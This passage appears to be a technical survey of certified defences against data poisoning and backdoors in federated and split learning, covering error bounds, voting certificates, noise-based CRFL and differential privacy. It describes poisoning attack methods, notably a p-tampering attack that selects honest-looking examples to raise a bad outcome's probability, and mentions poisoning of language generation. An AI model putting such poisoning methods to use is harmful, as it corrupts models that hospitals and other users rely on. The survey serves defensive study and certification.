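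Qiao and Valiant also found a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit when fewer than one phone in 900 is malicious, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) then looked for faster methods.

### More data per source or more sources?

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, asked the same question about training classifiers. They assumed that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. With $N$ sources of $m$ examples each, and fewer than half of the sources malicious, they proved that a learner can come within roughly

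$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Nm}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}$$

of the best possible error. The first term is the usual cost of having limited honest data, and the second is the cost of the attack. The table gives both for $\alpha=0.1$, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Sources | Examples per source | Limited data | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0032 | 0.0137 |
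| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |

The last two rows have the same total amount of data, but the attack adds ten times as much error when the data comes from many small sources. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that an attacker can sometimes force an error above $\alpha/(8m)$ no matter how many sources there are. That is far below the $\alpha/\sqrt m$ in their upper bound, so the true error from an attack could be much smaller than the table's figures.

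Their learner compares every pair of sources by finding the model whose average loss differs most between the two. It trusts any source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the trusted data. It does not need to know how many sources are malicious. The result shows only what is statistically possible, because searching through all possible models is impractical for neural networks and a federated server lacks the access to everyone's data that the learner needs.

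The learner must keep track of which source supplied each example. If it merges all the data first, an attacker can sometimes force an error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$, however much data each source has. For $\alpha=0.1$, that is 1.4%. Plain federated averaging has this weakness when each client takes one step on all its data per round, because this is then mathematically the same as training on the merged data.

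Few real federations meet the assumption that all honest sources are alike. When hospitals treat different patients, for example, collecting more records at each hospital does not make their data more alike, so the heterogeneity term in the lower bound for aggregation rules remains.

### Poison that looks like honest data

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, studied attackers who want to stay close to honest data. The attacker controls $k$ of $N$ parties, and a parameter $p$ limits how far the distribution of each controlled party's examples may move from the honest one. With $p=1$, the attacker can supply any data, while with $p=0.1$, about 90% of each controlled party's examples could still be honest.

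Suppose some bad outcome, such as misdiagnosing a particular patient, has probability $\mu$ when everyone is honest, because training depends on which examples the parties happen to draw. The attacker can raise this probability to about

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/N}.$$

In a federation of ten hospitals, an attacker who fully controls one could raise a 10% chance to 12.6%. If the attacker fully controlled three, the chance would rise to 20%. With one hospital and $p=0.1$, it would rise only to 10.2%.

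The attack works against any learning procedure. Whenever a party the attacker controls has to supply an example, the attacker draws one from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of training. The attacker submits the example if the simulation ends in the bad outcome, and otherwise usually draws another. An honest party could have supplied any of these examples, and their labels are correct if honest labels always are. A filter that examines records one at a time therefore has no basis for rejecting any of them.

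This attacker needs to see the examples the other parties have already supplied and know what they are likely to supply next. Few real attackers have this knowledge. The attack also cannot produce an outcome that honest data would never cause, because if $\mu$ is zero, it stays at zero under attack. The paper's main theorem gives a simpler formula, in which the chance of getting a good model falls by a factor of $1-pk/N$, but that formula cannot be right when $\mu$ is zero.

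### Majority votes among groups of clients

A certificate is a proof that poisoning up to some limit cannot change the model's prediction for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. No attack within that limit can reduce the model's accuracy on the test inputs below this share.

The simplest certificates come from voting. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides clients into separate groups by user ID, which clients cannot change after registration. Each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning. To classify an input, the server runs every model on it and takes the most common prediction.

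Suppose there are nine groups, each with its own model, and seven models answer "cat" while two answer "dog". One compromised client can corrupt only its group's model. At worst, that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of "cat" by two, from five to three.

| Compromised clients | Votes for "cat" | Votes for "dog" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Cat |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Cat |
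| 2 | 5 | 4 | Cat |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Dog |

A lead of $2k+1$ votes survives $k$ compromised clients, and a lead of $2k$ is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the winning label. Likewise, if an operator sees a lead of five votes and is sure that at most two clients are compromised, the same label would have won with no compromised clients.

The certificate counts compromised clients. It assumes that a single compromised client can dictate its group's answer, so it covers forged updates as well as poisoned data. This assumption is too pessimistic for a data-only attacker in a large group, but more realistic in very small groups, where one client may supply half of the data.

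Cao and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, averaging two clients each. On MNIST, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 81% when the data was evenly mixed and at most 74% when it was not. Clients did no more work than in ordinary federated learning, because each trained only one model and the small groups needed fewer rounds. But the operator has to store 500 models and query all of them for each prediction.

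The method also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, because each model learns from only a few clients. Using more groups lets the vote withstand more attackers but makes every model weaker. Ten hospitals could form five groups of two, and the result of a unanimous vote would then stay the same even if two hospitals were compromised. But each model would have learned from only two hospitals, which loses much of the benefit of training together.

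Groups can also overlap. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) introduced a version that trains each model on a random selection of clients. With 30 clients and groups of two, Cao and colleagues could still certify some predictions when eight clients were malicious. Eight is the maximum for this setup, because 47% of all possible pairs then include at least one malicious client, and with nine the share exceeds half.

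Voting is less reliable when clients hold very different data, because a random group may have no examples of some classes. To address this, the server in *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) asks every client for a trial update, uses these updates to sort the clients by type, and spreads each type across the groups. In image tests where different types of client had no classes in common, the method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

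Its certificate, however, counts only the votes that change after the groups are fixed, so it doesn't cover attacks on the grouping itself. A client can't change its user ID, but poisoned data changes its trial update, which could change how the server sorts all the clients. One compromised client might then affect more than one group. Nakada and colleagues address such attacks only partly, through experiments.

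### CRFL: one model with many noisy copies

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, avoid training hundreds of models by adding noise to one:

1. The server averages the clients' updates as usual.
2. If the resulting parameter vector is longer than a limit $\rho$, the server shortens it to that length.
3. The server adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients. It omits the noise in the last round.
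4. After training, the server makes 1,000 copies of the final model and adds fresh noise to each.
5. The copies vote on each input. From their vote shares, the server calculates how large a change to the poisoned examples the winning label would survive.

Because of the noise, clean and poisoned training can each produce a range of models. If the poison shifts this range only slightly compared with its width, the two ranges overlap so much that a prediction made by a clear majority of models in one must also be made by a majority in the other.

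Suppose $R$ attackers each have weight $a$ in the average, take $s$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$, and poison a share $r$ of each batch. They may also multiply their updates by $\gamma$. The certified size of the change to each poisoned example is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,a\,\gamma\,s\,\eta\,r\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2c}} .$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes when an example changes, and $c$ is a factor of at most 1 that can shrink with every clean round after the attack. Doubling the number of attackers halves the certified size. For a data-only attacker, $\gamma$ is 1. An attacker who multiplies updates by 100 reduces the certified size by a factor of 100. Scaling is the only kind of forged update the certificate covers.

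The proof requires a convex loss, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, on handwritten characters and loan records. The proof also assumes that all attackers poison their data in the same single round and behave honestly afterwards. Xie and colleagues expect it to extend to attacks at regular intervals, but poisoned records that stay in a hospital's archive violate the single-round assumption. The value of $L$ in their experiments applies only if labels stay the same, so those certified sizes do not cover label flipping, although the general theorem could cover it with a different value.

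Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data by any amount, so they assign CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against even one such client. The objection is weaker when trusted client software rejects impossible values, because this limits how much the data can change. The certificate might still cover only a small part of the remaining range.

Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that enough noise to stop F3BA, a newer attack, greatly reduced accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that, with four attackers among ten clients, its method had a certified accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 67.5% for CRFL.

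### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Its purpose is to stop outsiders from inferring that data from the result, but the same limit restricts an attacker. Let $M(D)$ be the model from a randomised training method, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one unit. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible models $E$,

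$$\Pr[M(D')\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in E]+\delta .$$

User-level privacy protects all of one client's data as a unit. The server shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length, sums the updates and adds noise. An attacker cannot avoid these steps by forging an update, so the limit on one client's influence also applies to forged updates.

Example-level privacy protects single training examples. Each client clips the gradient of every example and adds noise during its own training, so the guarantee holds only if clients run the prescribed program. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that even malicious clients run it and change only their data, which makes them data-only attackers.

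Both limits weaken quickly as the number of poisoned units grows. With $k$ units, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows by a factor of $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. The table shows the effect on a bad outcome that has a 1% chance without an attack, for $\varepsilon=0.63$ and $\delta=0.0029$.

| Poisoned units | Highest possible chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
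| 1 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 8 | No limit |

Xie and colleagues also derive certificates for individual predictions. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its preferred label over many training runs, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the next label. If $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, the preferred label stays the same as long as the number of poisoned units is below

$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

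With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, $K$ is 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two units. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would make it safe against ten if the confidences stayed the same. But stronger privacy requires more noise, and if that lowered the confidences to 0.6 and 0.4, the prediction would again be safe against only two.

The experiments show the same trade-off. On a simple task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s with 200 clients, the best setting was $\varepsilon\approx0.63$. The model was 97% accurate without an attack, and its most secure predictions were certified against about four compromised clients, or 2%. These numbers fell when clients held different mixtures of data.

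These certificates apply to predictions averaged over many training runs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the averages, which few federations could do, and each additional model weakens the privacy guarantee. They also derive a guarantee that does not require averaging predictions. It limits how much an attack can reduce the attacker's expected loss, which measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants. With $\varepsilon=0.63$ and two compromised clients, and ignoring $\delta$, an attack cannot reduce this loss below 28% of what it would be without an attack.

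The right privacy unit depends on the attacker's access. Example-level privacy could protect a hospital federation against a patient who alters a few records. It would give no useful guarantee against a clerk who alters 5,000, because the limit would have to hold for all 5,000 records at once. User-level privacy counts the clerk's hospital as one unit, but in a federation of ten, the noise would have to hide the effect of a tenth of the clients. That would probably reduce accuracy far more than hiding one phone among thousands.

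*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) continues the work of turning privacy guarantees into certificates against backdoors.

### Split learning and language models

Split learning appears to have no certificate yet. Defences such as *SecureSplit* and Xie and Lyu's HealSplit have been tested only in experiments, so a new attack could defeat them.

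Voting should also work in forms of split learning where clients hold different people's records. Each group would train its own client-side and server-side layers, so a compromised client could change only one vote, even if it trained last. The server would have to train and store a separate half-model for every group. Voting would not work in vertical split learning, because a compromised organisation would supply features to every model and so could affect every vote.

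Voting certificates also suit classification better than text generation, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead calculates the smallest number of poisoned training examples that could make a model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. The method is for central training, and one federated client with a large dataset could exceed that number.

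*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) comes closest to the data-only assumption. It analyses what the unmodified training program can produce from poisoned data, so it can certify models trained by ordinary gradient descent without dividing the data into groups. The voting certificates ignore the fact that data-only attackers can send only attainable updates, but a federated version of this method could use it. That version would have to track the poison's effect through hundreds of local steps on each client and through the server's averaging.
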